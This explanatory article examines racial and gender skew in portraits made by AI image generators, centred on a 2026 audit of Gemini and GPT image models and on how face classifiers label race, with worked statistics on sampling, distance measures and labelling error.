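# Racial skew in AI-generated portraits

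## How an image generator chooses a face, and what a skew is

An image generator, or text-to-image model, turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. When the prompt asks for a person without describing their appearance, many generators return mostly people whom a viewer or face-analysis software would label White. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave such prompts to two commercial generators, and over 96% of the faces were labeled White. A skew is a mix of groups that differs from a stated reference.

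Most of the research is motivated by concern about representational harm, which is harm caused by how a system depicts a group or by leaving the group out. This differs from the harm of denying people resources, as when a screening program rejects a qualified loan applicant. Generating portraits doesn't directly deny anyone resources, so critics of a skewed generator object mainly to how it represents people. Critics who speak of erasure mean that a group is almost absent from pictures of people in general.

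### From noise to a face

Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a picture, mix random noise into it, and have a neural network predict the noise they added. If z₀ is the clean picture and ε the noise, the mixture at stage t is

z_t = α_t z₀ + σ_t ε,

where the weight α_t on the picture shrinks and the weight σ_t on the noise grows until little but noise remains. The network receives the mixture, the stage and a caption. After enough examples it can run the process backwards. Generation starts from pure random noise, the network strips a little of it away at each step under the influence of the prompt, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. A different patch of starting noise leads to a different picture, even when the words are the same.

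Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, running it for 28 steps per picture, in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*. They trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the generator's internal activity partway through. For details stated in the prompt, its answers were about as accurate at step 6 as at step 21. For details the prompt left open, accuracy rose with later steps. The language model could already identify layout, lighting and viewpoint fairly well at step 6, while its accuracy on hair, clothing and colours improved much more later. Poor early accuracy is weak evidence that a detail is still open, since the information may be present in a form the language model misses. The results fit a process in which the unstated parts of a picture settle gradually, some well before others.

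According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the image generator inside GPT-4o is autoregressive, unlike the company's earlier DALL·E models, which use diffusion. An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, drawing each one at random with probabilities that depend on the prompt and the pieces already in place. Chance enters at a different point than in diffusion, but the same prompt still gives different pictures.

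Neither design can leave a photorealistic face blank. The phrase "a person" doesn't specify a skin colour, but a front-facing portrait must show one, along with a nose and eyes of some particular shape. In *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) point out that any description of reasonable length omits a lot of visual information, and they expect a model to fill the gap from correlations in its training data. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls the added detail "attribute hallucination" and gives the example of a prompt for "a doctor" that keeps producing a man in a white coat.

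A system can partly avoid the problem. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that it could keep the picture as vague as the words, for example by showing a stick figure or someone facing away from the viewer, or that it could return a set of varied pictures instead of one. The varied set is usually more practical, but someone has to decide which possibilities belong in it.

Experiments suggest that image generators determine unstated details partly in different layers from stated ones. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) generated pictures from open prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled them with software, and tested which layers of the network best predicted the label. Self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, predicted it better than cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt. Because a layer can predict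 the label without determining it, the team also altered the self-attention layers' activity. Adjusting two to four of these layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 cut the distance between the model's racial mix and a chosen reference from 0.558 to 0.266, on a measure similar to the one defined below, with little change in picture quality.

### Why an audit needs hundreds of pictures

A single portrait of a White man could come from a model that produces only White men, or from one with a perfectly even mix, which produces White men some of the time. The portrait barely helps to tell the two models apart, and there is nothing wrong with it as a picture of a person.

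Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same point with objects in *DefaultShift*. They compared image generators with faster versions meant to replace them, using prompts that named an object but not its colour. Each version could produce plausible cars, but the versions favoured different colours, a difference that appeared only over repeated samples. When the prompt named a colour, the gap between original and replacement shrank by 74% to 90% across the five replacements they checked.

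The quantity to measure is p(r | x), the probability that a picture generated at random from the prompt x shows a face that gets the racial label r. The label records perceived race, judged from looks, because a generated face has no true race to check it against. An auditor can't read p(r | x) directly off a commercial model, so they have to send the same prompt many times, label each picture and count how many get the label r.

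The number of pictures needed to measure a skew depends on how rare the groups are. If a group's true share is 5%, a batch of ten pictures will include nobody from that group about 60% of the time. This falls to 36% for a batch of twenty and less than 1% for a batch of a hundred. With 400 pictures, the estimate of that 5% share will usually fall within about two percentage points of the truth. Balestri generated 400 pictures per prompt from each model, and Zaleska and colleagues used 500 when they measured bias. OpenAI generated only 20 per prompt across a set of prompts, which is enough to estimate the average for the set but gives only a rough estimate for any one prompt.

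Larger samples reduce only random error. If the software consistently mislabels faces, a million pictures will have the same error as a thousand.

### The model's prior and the pull of a word

A neutral prompt, such as "a person", "a human being" or "someone", names no race, gender, age, job or place. If several neutral prompts give nearly the same racial mix, that mix is the model-level prior, written here as p₀(r).

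It matters whether a skew recurs across different wordings, because a phrase can be neutral in one respect and loaded in another. In Balestri's test of OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, "a human being" produced 99% men and "someone" produced 27.5%, so neither figure would serve as the model's prior for gender. Balestri attributes the racial mix to the model and not to the phrasing because it stayed much the same across all four wordings. However, all four prompts also contained the word "photorealistic", so the test cannot rule out that this word contributed to the mix.

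A prompt-linked cue is a word or phrase, such as a surname, city, job or emotion, that moves the mix away from the prior. To find its effect, an auditor adds the cue to a neutral prompt, holds everything else fixed, and compares the two mixes. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested emotions this way. Its neutral prompt asked for a photorealistic, front-facing portrait of a person, and the variants inserted "sad", "angry" or another emotion word before "person". The paper treats the neutral output as each model's "generative prior" and attributes any change from it to the emotion word.

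A single number for the size of the change is the total variation distance, or TVD:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(r) − q(r)|

The sum runs over all the racial labels. The result is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no group in common. Here is an invented example, with three groups and a surname added to a neutral prompt:

| Invented mix | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
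| Neutral prompt | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Same prompt with a surname | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Change, in percentage points | −30 | +25 | +5 |

The TVD is ½ × (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.30, so 30 of every 100 pictures would have to switch labels to turn one mix into the other. The sum is halved because it counts each switched picture twice, once in the group it leaves and once in the group it joins.

The number doesn't show which groups gained or lost. A surname that produced 60/10/30 would also score 0.30, though the main gain would go to group C, so a careful audit also reports the signed change for each group. The prior also limits how far a cue can move the mix. Starting from 90/5/5, a word that pulls towards group A can move the mix by at most 0.10, while a word that pulls towards group B could move it by up to 0.95. A small measured effect may therefore mean that the word is weak or that the mix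 had little room to move in that direction.

Chance inflates the TVD too. Two batches from the same model will never match exactly, and because the formula drops the minus signs, the differences add up instead of cancelling. In simulations where the two true mixes were equal, Yin and colleagues found that 64 images per batch still gave an average distance of 0.197. Their main test sorted images into eleven colours, and fewer categories produce less noise. For the invented 90/5/5 mix, the spurious distance would average roughly 0.05 with 64 images per batch and 0.02 with 400. A measured distance of 0.30 would be far outside that range, but 0.04 from small batches might be due to chance alone. Wei and colleagues generated 1,000 faces for each model and prompt, and nearly all their 95% intervals for the TVD were less than 0.03 wide.

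### Skewed compared with what?

An audit can measure the effect of a cue by comparing the outputs with the model's own prior. To judge whether the prior itself is skewed, the audit needs an outside distribution for comparison, called the reference mix. The verdict can change completely depending on which reference mix the audit uses.

OpenAI published a racial breakdown for GPT-4o's generator that shows how far. The prompts described individuals without giving their race; some were not neutral in the sense used here, since they included jobs such as "a doctor". Of the people in the pictures, 67% were labelled White, 19% Black, and the remaining 14% fell into five other groups. With those five merged into one, the distances come out like this:

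| Reference mix | White | Black | All others | TVD from GPT-4o's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented national census | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.04 |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.34 |
| World population, as estimated by Wei and colleagues | about 11% | 16.9% | about 72% | about 0.58 |

So the same pictures would nearly match the population of the invented country but differ greatly from the world's. For a single group, even the direction of the skew can depend on the comparison. Black people, at 19%, are slightly over-represented compared with the world estimate but heavily under-represented compared with equal thirds.

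Equal shares are not a neutral standard, because they depend on how finely people are divided into groups. If the five smaller groups stay separate, an equal share for each of the seven groups is about 14%. For the same pictures, the distance from equality then rises from 0.34 to 0.57, and Black people become over-represented.

Population figures are also an imperfect baseline. No worldwide statistics on race exist, so Wei and colleagues estimated them. They assigned each country's population to one racial group, counting Europe and Northern America as White and Sub-Saharan Africa as Black, and used national census data to break down mixed countries such as the United States and Canada. The estimate is a reasonable approximation, but it depends on how they chose to group people. It also leaves open whether the world's population is the right comparison. Hunyuan, one of the Chinese generators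 they tested, produced about 90% Asian faces from the neutral prompt, which is a strong skew relative to the world's population but a much smaller one relative to China's.

Some skew scores have an unstated reference built in. OpenAI measures skew with Shannon entropy, on a scale where 0 means that every face falls into one group and 1 means that all groups have equal shares. The reference is therefore equal shares, although OpenAI says its data don't imply a single "correct" balance. Entropy also doesn't reflect which group is in the majority. A generator that produces 90% White faces would get the same score as one that produces 90% Black faces if the remaining 10% split the same way.

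Yin and colleagues call their reference a behavioural baseline, not an ideal, and a census should be treated with the same caution. An auditor can measure how far a generator's output is from the population of a country or the world, but the claim that it ought to match that population needs a separate argument. The choice of reference matters less when the mix is more extreme. A mix that is 96% one group is far from both equal shares and the world's population, though an auditor could still find a country that it fits. OpenAI has published figures before, but its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which covers its newer image models, gives no racial breakdown of the people they generate, so anyone who wants one has to send the prompts and count the results.

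## Two commercial generators asked for "a person"

### The first studies of "a person"

Researchers began publishing audits of racial skew soon after the free image generator Stable Diffusion appeared in 2022. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2023), Bianchi and colleagues used prompts that named jobs and character traits but no race or gender. According to Balestri's summary, the pictures exaggerated existing racial and gender disparities, and asking for the opposite of a stereotype had only a limited effect.

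Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) later quantified that last point in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, working mainly with Qwen-Image, an open generator from the Chinese company Alibaba. They picked out scenes in which all three of its pictures showed a stereotype that the prompt hadn't mentioned, such as a particular gender for a particular job. They then got the stereotype 97% of the time when they asked for it explicitly, but when they asked for the opposite, they got it 54% of the time, and 31% of the pictures still showed the stereotype.

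Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) asked whom Stable Diffusion draws when the prompt says only "a person". Their paper's title begins *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man*. According to Balestri, the pictures most resembled those of light-skinned Western men and least resembled those of non-binary people and people from outside the West. A year earlier, Wolfe and Caliskan had found a related pattern in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP tended to label White and male faces simply "person", but to mark race or gender for other faces.

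However, pictures of "a person" could be closest to those of Western men either because nearly all of them show such men or because a modest majority do. To tell these cases apart, someone has to generate many pictures and count the faces.

### Race in 3,200 pictures

Balestri's February 2026 audit tested two commercial systems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (nicknamed Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by a comma and the word "photorealistic". Balestri sent each prompt to each model 400 times, for 1,600 pictures per model and 3,200 in all.

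The requests went through the developer interfaces of two cloud platforms, Google Cloud for Gemini and Microsoft's Azure for GPT, and Balestri used the versions available on 28 January 2026. Apart from the picture size, every setting stayed at its default, and Balestri discarded nothing. The software found a face in every picture. If there were several, it took the largest, and then estimated the person's race, gender and age from the face. The racial labels came out as follows:

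| Racial label | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1,535 (95.9%) | 1,550 (96.9%) |
| Latino or Hispanic | 42 (2.6%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Middle Eastern | 23 (1.4%) | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 38 (2.4%) |
| Asian | 0 | 6 (0.4%) |

The "over 96%" in the paper's abstract holds for the two models together (96.4%), but Gemini alone falls just short of it. Each model's racial mix has a total variation distance of about 0.85 from Wei and colleagues' estimate for the world's population.

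The one-point difference between the models' White shares could easily be due to chance. The models differ mainly in their non-White faces. The software labelled all 65 of Gemini's as Latino or Middle Eastern, but labelled 38 of GPT's 50 as Black. Balestri compared the two mixes with a chi-square test, which adds up how far each count departs from what would be expected if both models had the same underlying mix. The total was 94.07, far more than chance would produce, but White faces contribute less than 0.1 of the 94.07. The TVD between the models is only 0.04 because the groups on which they differ make up a small part of the output.

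The zeros in the table don't prove that a model never draws such a face. If Gemini's true share of Black faces were p, the probability of getting none in 1,600 independent pictures would be

(1 − p)^1600.

If the true share were 0.1%, the probability of a zero would be 20%, so a zero would not be surprising. The probability falls to 4% for a share of 0.2% and to about 0.03% for a share of 0.5%. By the usual 5% standard, the audit therefore rules out a share above roughly 0.2%. The same limit applies to Asian faces from Gemini and Middle Eastern faces from GPT. The limit for any single phrase is looser, about 0.75%, because each phrase had only 400 pictures.

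At a share of 0.2%, a person who asked Gemini for one portrait a day would wait about a year and a half, on average, to see a Black face. If the model had matched the world estimate of 16.9%, about 270 of its 1,600 pictures would have shown a Black person. GPT produced six pictures of Asian faces, or one in 267, and a casual user would hardly notice the difference between that and none.

These limits allow for chance but not for the software's labelling mistakes. If it had labelled some of Gemini's Black faces as Latino, for example, the count of zero would be wrong no matter how many pictures Balestri generated.

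The portraits also covered a narrow range of ages. The software estimated an average age of 26.5 for Gemini's portraits and 31.7 for GPT's, and both models rarely drew children or old people.

### Gender followed the wording

The two models agreed on race but had opposite defaults for gender. Gemini drew women in 93.7% of its pictures, and GPT drew men in 70.6%. The combined figure, 61.5% women, describes neither of them. The share also depended on the phrase:

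| Prompt, followed by "photorealistic" | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

GPT produced mostly women only when asked for "someone". Balestri calls the effect of wording on Gemini negligible, which understates it. Gemini produced 2 men in 400 pictures when asked for "someone" and 54 when asked for "a human being". The effect looks small mainly because women remained a large majority with every wording.

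The phrases fall in the same order in both columns, from "a human being" with the most men to "someone" with the fewest, though the models started from very different levels. Two unrelated orderings of four phrases would match one time in 24, so this is suggestive at best. It would fit each model having its own gender default, with each phrase shifting that default in a similar direction in both models.

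Other experiments found that small changes in wording changed the gender balance of generated pictures. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) analysed 1,344 pictures from DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. The prompt "person" produced women more often than men, while "competent person" produced more men.

De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, tested prompts such as "a successful person" on four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Across the four, 81.2% of the people drawn as "successful" were men. The team generated the same number of pictures with each model, so even if the other three drew only men, Gemini must have drawn men roughly a quarter of the time, compared with 1% for "a person" in Balestri's audit. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different labelling software and Balestri's prompts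 included the word "photorealistic", but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a single adjective can shift a default that looks almost absolute.

### Does the racial skew belong to the model?

Balestri argues that the racial mix reflects a model-level prior. That argument depends on the mix staying stable across the four phrases, but the paper reports race only by model, not by phrase, so readers can't check how stable it was.

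The totals limit how much the racial mix could have varied between phrases. Even if all 65 of Gemini's non-White faces came from a single phrase, 335 of that phrase's 400 faces, or 83.8%, would have been White. The equivalent minimum for GPT is 87.5%. The choice of phrase could therefore have changed either model's racial mix by no more than about 16 percentage points, whereas it changed GPT's share of men by 72.

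A moderate effect of wording could still be hidden in the totals. If all 38 of GPT's Black faces came from "someone", that prompt produced 9.5% Black faces and the other three produced none. Balestri has published the 3,200 pictures and their skin-tone measurements, so other researchers can label the faces and count them by phrase. That count would be useful because Gemini's average skin tone did vary with the wording.

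Even if the results were perfectly stable across the four prompts, the word "photorealistic" or the use of English, which all four shared, could plausibly have skewed them towards White faces. Training images with "photorealistic" in their captions might be an unusual selection, and a request in English might weakly hint that the person lives in an English-speaking country.

Most of this objection fails for gender, given Balestri's own data. The same English words produced mostly men from one model and mostly women from the other, so the words alone can't account for the result. But the two models agree on race, which a shared cue in the wording would explain as well as similar priors would.

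The Chinese generator Hunyuan drew mostly Asian faces from a neutral prompt that also asked for a photorealistic portrait, so the word "photorealistic" doesn't produce White faces by itself. Wei and colleagues found that three other open models, Proteus, SANA and Kolors, drew overwhelmingly White faces from the same prompt. The word could still add to the skew in Gemini and GPT, and the simplest way to find out would be to repeat Balestri's audit without it. To test the effect of language, an auditor could translate the prompts into Hindi, Arabic and Chinese, for example.

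The results may also reflect more than the models themselves. Balestri audited both systems as black boxes, looking only at their inputs and outputs. A company can add its own instructions to a request before the generator processes it, and an outside auditor would see only the combined result. Strictly speaking, Balestri measured the prior of each model as Google Cloud or Azure supplied it in January 2026. This distinction makes no difference to users, but it matters to anyone looking for the cause of the skew.

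### A second team and an earlier OpenAI model

Gauri Sood, a student at Harvard, ran a similar test for an undergraduate thesis supervised by the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, Sood's team asked GPT-Image-1, a predecessor of GPT Image 1.5, 100 times for a realistic image of a human. Nearly every picture showed a White man in his thirties with dark hair and dark eyes. The team got the same result with "person", "human being" or "somebody" in place of "human".

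Harvard College's *Thesis Investigates AI-Image Bias* adds that Sood changed the structure of the prompts and sometimes specified one trait, such as gender. The model then kept its default for the unspecified traits. Google's Nano Banana had an equally consistent but different default, a young White woman.

These results closely match Balestri's. Both teams got White men from OpenAI's models and White women from Google's. The match also weakens the suspicion that the word "photorealistic" affected the results, since Sood's prompt didn't use it, although it did use the similar word "realistic" and the prompts were again in English. Neither account gives exact percentages, and a group that never appears in 100 pictures could still make up as much as 3% of a model's output.

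The two audits differ only on gender. Sood's team got a man nearly every time they asked for "somebody", while Balestri got mostly women with "someone". The two words mean almost the same thing, so the difference more likely comes from a change between versions of OpenAI's model. The results for "a person" support this, since men appeared in nearly all of the older model's pictures but in only 63.7% of the newer one's. If so, the model's default toward men weakened while its racial default stayed the same.

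Sood's result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o's image generator, which the company offers to developers as GPT-Image-1. OpenAI reported a White share of 67%. At that rate, about 33 of Sood's 100 pictures should have shown someone from another group, and the gap between that number and Sood's count is too large to be due to chance.

The results may differ because some of OpenAI's prompts named a job. The company may also have labelled the faces differently or tested the generator with other instructions in place. Nobody can tell how much each possible factor contributed without both sets of pictures. The disagreement is a good reason not to treat either number as the model's overall racial mix.

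One of Sood's experiments used an adapted form of verbalized sampling, which asks a language model to list several possible answers with their probabilities instead of giving only one. The people in the resulting pictures were markedly more diverse. The model could evidently draw a wider range of people, but it almost never did when asked simply for "a human".

### Newer generators

Since Balestri's tests, Google and OpenAI have released successor models, including Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 2. Several audits from the second half of 2026 cover these newer models but address somewhat different questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about whom the models draw when asked for "a person".

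Dai and colleagues gave both models short scene descriptions that left race or some other trait unspecified. Another AI model then rated each picture from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed a known stereotype. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16. The team had kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 scenes for which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype, so these averages don't describe typical scenes. But the team didn't use the Google or OpenAI models to select the scenes, so those models' high scores show that they share many of Qwen-Image's defaults.

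The scores can't be converted into racial shares, because the stereotype isn't always a White person. For a scene with someone sprinting on a track, the stereotype is a Black person, so a high score would mean more Black faces. In one of the paper's examples, which resembles Balestri's finding, all four models in the comparison drew a White couple when asked for a bride and groom at an outdoor wedding.

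Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21% of the requests, mostly ones in the race, religion and profession categories. Balestri didn't have this problem. When a model refuses some requests, an auditor can count only the faces it drew, and their mix may differ from what the model would have produced if it had filled every request.

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) is the widest audit of the year, covering 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8. Most of its prompts state a race or nationality, a gender and a job, but some leave out the race or nationality. The team used the images to study attractiveness, but they could also show which race each model tends to depict when asked for, say, a lawyer or a cook.

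In all 27 generators, faces from prompts for a White person scored higher on both of the team's main automated measures than faces from prompts for a Black or Nigerian person. The gap between White and Black faces was much smaller when the team applied the same measures to photographs of real people. A generator may therefore depict someone from the group a user names but still portray that group differently from others.

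Balestri used only prompts for one person, and prompts for a group may give different results. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) compared the two on GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4, with prompts such as a software engineer debugging a project or a team at a software company. For most kinds of group prompt, the majority of pictures showed a mix of skin tones. Gender was also more balanced in groups than in pictures of one person. GPT Image 2 showed no significant skew toward men in groups, and Imagen 4 showed a much weaker skew than in its pictures of one person.

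These prompts aren't neutral, and skin tone isn't the same as race, but the result suggests that a model doesn't draw each person in a group as it would draw a single portrait. If a generator drew each member of a five-person team independently, with a 96% chance of drawing a White person each time, about 82% of its teams would be entirely White. A model could instead have learned that pictures of teams usually show a variety of people, and still draw a White person when the picture shows only one.

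## How a generated face is given a racial label

Balestri's figure of 96.4% White is the share of 3,200 generated faces that DeepFace, a free software library, labeled White, so it can be no more accurate than those labels. Other audits used labels from different software, a general-purpose AI model or people.

### From a picture to a count

A neural network called RetinaFace locates the face in a portrait from Balestri's batch. The software then crops the picture to the face, rotates it so that the head is upright, and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. Cropping removes most of the clothing and background, so the label depends mainly on the face.

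A second network, the classifier, converts the pixels into a raw score s_k for each racial category k on a fixed list. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j)

DeepFace gives each face a score in six racial categories, and the scores add up to 100%. For example, a generated face might score 48% White, 27% Latino, 17% Middle Eastern, 4% Indian, 2% Asian and 2% Black. The software labels the face with the highest-scoring category, so the auditor counts it as White.

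This last step discards the classifier's uncertainty. A batch of 400 such faces would count as 100% White, although the classifier gave each one a less than 50% chance of being White. The list also has no option for an unclear face, so every detected face is assigned to a group. Balestri's paper reports only the final labels, so readers can't tell how many faces were only narrowly classified as White.

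### Who or what does the labelling

Wei and colleagues labeled faces with FairFace, a classifier trained on a photograph collection of the same name. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can answer questions about pictures. In *T2IBias*, Sufian, Distante and colleagues (2025) audited five open generators with a panel of nine people.

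| Method | Training | Categories | Check on the racial labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | FairFace photographs | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Latino or Hispanic, Middle Eastern | 68% correct on real photographs |
| FairFace | FairFace photographs | Seven originally; White, Black, Asian and Others in the audit | 90% correct on real photographs with the four broader groups; further tests on generated faces |
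| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General training data, not public | White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, Other | Comparison with two people on 300 generated pictures |
| Nine human raters | None described | White, Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, South Asian, Latino or Hispanic, Middle Eastern | No agreement figure reported |

Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) created FairFace, a set of 108,501 face photographs, because most existing sets were heavily White. A classifier they trained on one of the older sets correctly labelled 97% of the White faces in new photographs but only 35% of the others. They took most of the FairFace pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr and adjusted how many came from each country until seven groups were roughly equal in size: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino.

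Three paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each photograph in the FairFace dataset. If at least two agreed, Kärkkäinen and Joo kept that label. If not, they asked three more workers, and discarded the photograph if the new workers disagreed too. Later they trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand the photographs where the model and the workers differed. An answer from FairFace therefore counts as "correct" if it matches what most of a few strangers saw in the photograph, even if the person pictured identifies differently.

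DeepFace learned from the same photographs and crowd labels as FairFace. In a tutorial, *Race and Ethnicity Prediction in Keras*, its developer explains that he took a network built to recognise individual people, kept its early layers, and retrained the last seven to choose among six racial categories, with the two Asian groups combined. The retrained network chose the right label for 68% of the photographs held back from training. Adding a second collection of photographs raised this to 72%, but required merging Latino and Middle Eastern faces into one "Others" group, so he kept the six-category version. Because DeepFace and FairFace share training data, they may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that either is right.

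Wei and colleagues tested FairFace on the Chicago Face Database, a research set of portrait photographs, and found that it did substantially worse on Latino and Indian faces than on the rest. They then merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into "Others". The 90% accuracy they report applies to this shorter list of categories.

In Kärkkäinen and Joo's own tests with the finer list, the classifier performed much better on some groups than others. On photographs from tweets, news outlets and protests, FairFace matched the human label for 92.8% of White faces, 81.5% of Black, 76.4% of East Asian, 74.2% of Middle Eastern, 61.1% of Indian, 37.6% of Southeast Asian and 24.7% of Latino faces.

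People, like software, have trouble assigning a race to some generated faces, so better software would not necessarily solve the problem. Wei and colleagues asked 19 volunteers to label 300 generated faces, 50 from each of six groups, and took the race named in the prompt as the right answer. The volunteers were right for 97% of Black faces, 96% of Asian faces and 89% of White faces. But they called Middle Eastern faces "Indian" more often than "Middle Eastern", and split Latino faces almost equally between "Latino" and "Middle Eastern".

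The volunteers' errors may be partly due to the generators, however. Wei and colleagues noticed that when they asked Hunyuan or Stable Diffusion 3.5 for an Indian person, the face often looked Latino. A rater who labels such a face "Latino" has arguably described it correctly.

The team also measured how far apart the groups lie in FairFace's internal representation of faces. The averages for White, Black and Asian faces were separated by about six to seven times the typical spread within a group. For Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces, the separation was less than half of that spread. Wei and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is not specific to FairFace. The volunteers' results support that conclusion better than this measurement, which can't establish it because it was made inside FairFace.

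Sufian and colleagues used human raters instead of classifiers, reasoning that automated tools carry biases from their training data. The nine raters, aged 25 to 55, were Black, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian and White. Each rater labelled 5,000 pictures independently, and each picture was given the majority label. The paper lists no East or Southeast Asian rater, though one of the generators, Qwen-Image, produced mostly East Asian faces.

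The team left out pictures on which the raters reached no consensus, which can bias the result, and the paper doesn't give the number of pictures excluded. Suppose all the raters call 80 of 100 faces White but split over whether the other 20 are Latino or Middle Eastern. If ten of those 20 are dropped because no label gets a majority, the White share rises from 80% to 89%, even though nobody mislabelled a White face.

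### Agreement and kappa

A generated face has no true race, so auditors usually check a label by seeing whether another observer gives the same one. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading, because two observers will often agree by chance when one label is common. If two people each labeled 90% of faces White and the rest non-White at random, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

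Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two people in the example agreed on 91% of faces, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Mucher and colleagues had two members of their team label 300 randomly chosen pictures from their audit. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.786, and with Gemini somewhat less, at 0.715 on average. By a common convention, a kappa above 0.6 is "substantial" agreement. Because the two people sometimes disagreed, no labeller could have matched both of them on every picture.

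For the Hispanic category alone, agreement fell to 0.463 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters. The competing label was White in 59% of the disagreements about this category and Asian in 33%. Gemini tended to label faces Hispanic when the two people called them White, which reduced the White share in that audit. Mucher and colleagues warn that this tendency makes their Hispanic figures unreliable.

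Kappas from different audits aren't directly comparable, because chance agreement depends on the mix of faces. If two raters each label 96% of a batch White and agree on 96% of the pictures, kappa is only about 0.48. Mucher and colleagues chose surnames, places and jobs associated with several racial groups, so their pictures were much more varied than Balestri's.

### Could labelling errors produce a 96% majority?

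*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) points out that, in audits of generated faces generally, even a highly accurate classifier can badly mismeasure each group's share. The size of the error depends on the classifier's accuracy for each class separately, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to that error.

Let p be the share of faces that a careful panel of viewers would call White. Let s be the fraction of those faces that the software labels White, and f the fraction of all other faces that it wrongly labels White. The measured share is then

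q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Two hypothetical classifiers both average 90% accuracy across the two groups, but classifier A makes most of its mistakes on non-White faces (s = 0.98, f = 0.18) and classifier B makes most of its mistakes on White faces (s = 0.82, f = 0.02).

| Share a panel would call White | Share measured with A | Share measured with B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 18% |
| 60% | 66% | 50% |
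| 95% | 94% | 78% |

For the middle batch, one auditor would report that two-thirds of the faces are White, and the other would report half. Classifier A's error is largest when White faces are rare, because there are many other faces to mislabel. Its result is almost correct when nearly all the faces are White.

The true share of White faces in the panel is p = (q − f) / (s − f), where q is the share of all faces that the software labels White, s is the share of White faces it labels White, and f is the share of other faces it labels White. Balestri reports no test of DeepFace on the generated portraits, so s and f are unknown. An auditor can still calculate how large the errors would have to be to overturn Balestri's finding. Setting s to 1, which assumes the software never misses a White face, gives the lowest p for any given f and is therefore the worst case for the finding.

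FairFace mislabelled 36% of the non-White faces in Kärkkäinen and Joo's outside photographs. If DeepFace did the same and labelled all of those faces White, a measured White share of 96.4% would mean that a panel would label about 94% of the faces White. Under the harsher assumption that all the non-White faces were Latino, the group FairFace mislabelled 75% of the time, the panel's share would be about 85%. If the batch were really half White, DeepFace would have had to label 93% of the non-White faces White to produce the 96.4% figure.

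These error rates come from a different classifier tested on messier pictures, so they are only a rough guide. FairFace recognised 92.8% of White faces in the outside photographs. At that rate, even an entirely White batch would have a smaller share of faces labelled White than Balestri's 96.4%, so the rates for clear, front-facing portraits must be different. DeepFace could also be worse than FairFace on some groups. Having people label a few hundred of the portraits would allow the error rates to be measured directly.

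Wei and colleagues checked FairFace on generated faces by comparing its labels with the race requested in the prompt. FairFace labelled no more than 2% of the requested Asian faces as White. It labelled only 70% of the requested White faces as White when the prompt asked for a happy person, and 80% when it asked for a disgusted one. Missing this many White faces would make a White majority look smaller than it is.

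Labelling errors could therefore conceal a sizeable Latino or Middle Eastern minority among Balestri's White faces, but they are very unlikely to have created the White majority. Classifiers and people both recognise Black faces well, so Gemini's count of zero Black faces is fairly secure. The split of its non-White faces between Latino and Middle Eastern is much less reliable. DeepFace also has an Indian category, but it gave that label to none of the 3,200 faces, since the published counts for the other categories add up to 1,600 for each model. Some of Gemini's non-White faces might still look Indian to a human viewer.

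### Measuring colour instead of race

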